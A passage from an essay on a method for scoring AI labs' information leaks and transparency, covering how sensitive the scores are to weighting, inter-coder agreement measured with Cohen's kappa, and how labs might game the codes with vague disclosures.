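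The ranking is hard to defend because Anthropic exposed product code, while OpenAI may have exposed staff discussions of how it builds its models. Anthropic scores higher mostly because its leaks are recent and it admitted to the larger one.

### Changing the weights

The leak scores change a lot under other reasonable assumptions. For example, someone who believes one serious leak is worse than several small ones could square the severity.

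| Assumption | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.22 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Old leaks keep their full weight | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0 |
| Severity squared | 1.22 | 1.04 | 0 |
| Both changes | 1.80 | 3.60 | 0 |
| One undetected leak added to each lab | 3.34 | 2.64 | 2.12 |

The same evidence gives Anthropic more than twice OpenAI's score in the first row and half of OpenAI's score in the fourth. A two-year half-life is sensible for a training trick that rivals will soon discover for themselves, but someone judging how well a lab protects its secrets might want old failures to count for longer.

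The last row is for a hypothetical severe leak that happened a year ago and was never found, scored as if it were certain. It adds 3 × 1 × 0.71 = 2.12 points, more than all the documented leaks at the three labs together. If DeepSeek alone had such a leak, its score would go from the best to the worst. Finding no leaks in a search doesn't rule out several a year, so the totals are too sensitive to undiscovered leaks to rank the labs. The list of cases is more useful, since readers can apply their own weights.

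The practice figures are much more stable. Doubling the weight of any one item leaves DeepSeek's figure between 46% and 58%, and neither of the other labs' figures rises above 25%. The choice of models matters about as much. A fuller account of V4.1-Flash could raise DeepSeek's score to 12 out of 18, or 67%.

"The last three flagships" also covers different periods for different labs. Anthropic released its three within five months in 2026, while DeepSeek's go back to December 2025. A fixed two-year window would avoid this, but a lab with few releases would then be judged on only one or two models.

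### When a second coder disagrees

A second person should code the same models without seeing the first set of codes. If she gives Fable 5.2's data a 0, because she thinks any competitor would have assumed what Anthropic disclosed, Anthropic's figure falls from 17% to 11%. If she gives V4-Pro's training lessons a 2, DeepSeek's figure rises from 50% to 56%.

The coders still agree on 25 of the 27 cells, or 93%. That sounds better than it is, because most of the codes are zeros and two careless coders would often agree by luck. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure called kappa that corrects for this:

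κ = (p − e) ÷ (1 − e)

Here p is the share of cells on which the coders agree, and e is the share expected if each coder had assigned the same codes to cells at random. In this example p is 0.93 and e is 0.45, so kappa is about 0.87. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed a closely related measure, advised researchers to rely on data that score at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data that score between 0.667 and 0.8.

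But this second coder has been inconsistent. Anthropic's summary is essentially the same for all three Fable models, so if it scores 0 for 5.2, it should score 0 for the other two. Changing those two cells as well lowers Anthropic's figure to 0 and kappa to 0.73. Among Anthropic's nine cells alone, the coders still agree on six, but kappa is 0 because someone who wrote 0 in every cell without reading anything would have agreed with the first coder just as often.

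One disagreement about what counts as "partial" can therefore determine a lab's whole figure. The coders should discuss such cases, rewrite the rule and recode every model it affects. They should publish the kappa from before that discussion, because a kappa calculated afterwards mostly measures how well they compromised. Even a kappa of 1 wouldn't show that the method is good, since two people can apply a bad rule in the same way.

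For codes with a natural order, Cohen's later weighted kappa is a better choice because it counts a disagreement between 0 and 2 as worse than one between 0 and 1.

### Fairness and gaming

Labs score worse under this method when they are candid. If Anthropic had said nothing about the Claude Code leak in March 2026, outsiders could still have examined the files, but the confidence would have been 0.8 and the score would have been 0.63 instead of 0.79. While OpenAI was keeping quiet about its forum break-in, a scorer would have given that case a zero.

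One remedy is to cap the confidence at what outside evidence alone would support, and to record separately how quickly the lab told the public. But if a lab confessed to a serious leak that nobody else would have found, the cap would reduce the leak's score to almost nothing, so the case would have to stay on the published list whatever its score.

Large labs also attract more reporters, so more of their leaks become public. Even if the scorer runs the same searches for every lab, she will find more about companies that journalists follow closely. Dividing each lab's score by the number of news articles about it would make the scores less accurate, because a big leak leads to many articles, which would partly offset the leak's effect on the score. She could instead compare each lab only with its own past, but then she couldn't give most readers the ranking they want.

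DeepSeek's leak score of zero is partly a result of its openness, since nobody gains anything by stealing the layer settings of a model that anyone can download. A scorer can show this by listing what each lab still keeps secret next to its leaks. For DeepSeek, the list would include the mix of its training data and the tasks it used in reinforcement learning. The scorer can't turn this list into a number without guessing how important each secret is. Dividing the leak score by the share of information withheld doesn't help, because DeepSeek's result would still be zero.

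A lab can also game the practice codes with vague text. Anthropic earned three points by publishing nearly the same summary three times. A lab that wanted a point for architecture could write that its model uses "an efficient modern attention design", which sounds informative, though a competitor could learn nothing from it.

To guard against this, the coder should write down, for every 1, what a competitor or copyright holder can now do that they couldn't before. If the coder can't think of anything, the code is 0. This requires someone who knows the field well, and experts often have ties to one of the labs.

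A score of 2 needs a stricter test, such as asking an independent team to reproduce the item from the published material. At full scale this would be very expensive, since even a fairly small model like Olmo 3 cost millions of dollars to train. A smaller trial would be affordable, but it might miss problems that appear only in large models, such as the jumps in prediction error that DeepSeek had to fix.

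More detailed questions would leave less room for vague answers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* asks separately how a developer processes its data, why, and how it implements each method, while the scoring method here has a single code for everything about data. But answering a hundred such questions is a lot of work for a company, and the index's team found that scores depended considerably on companies' effort.
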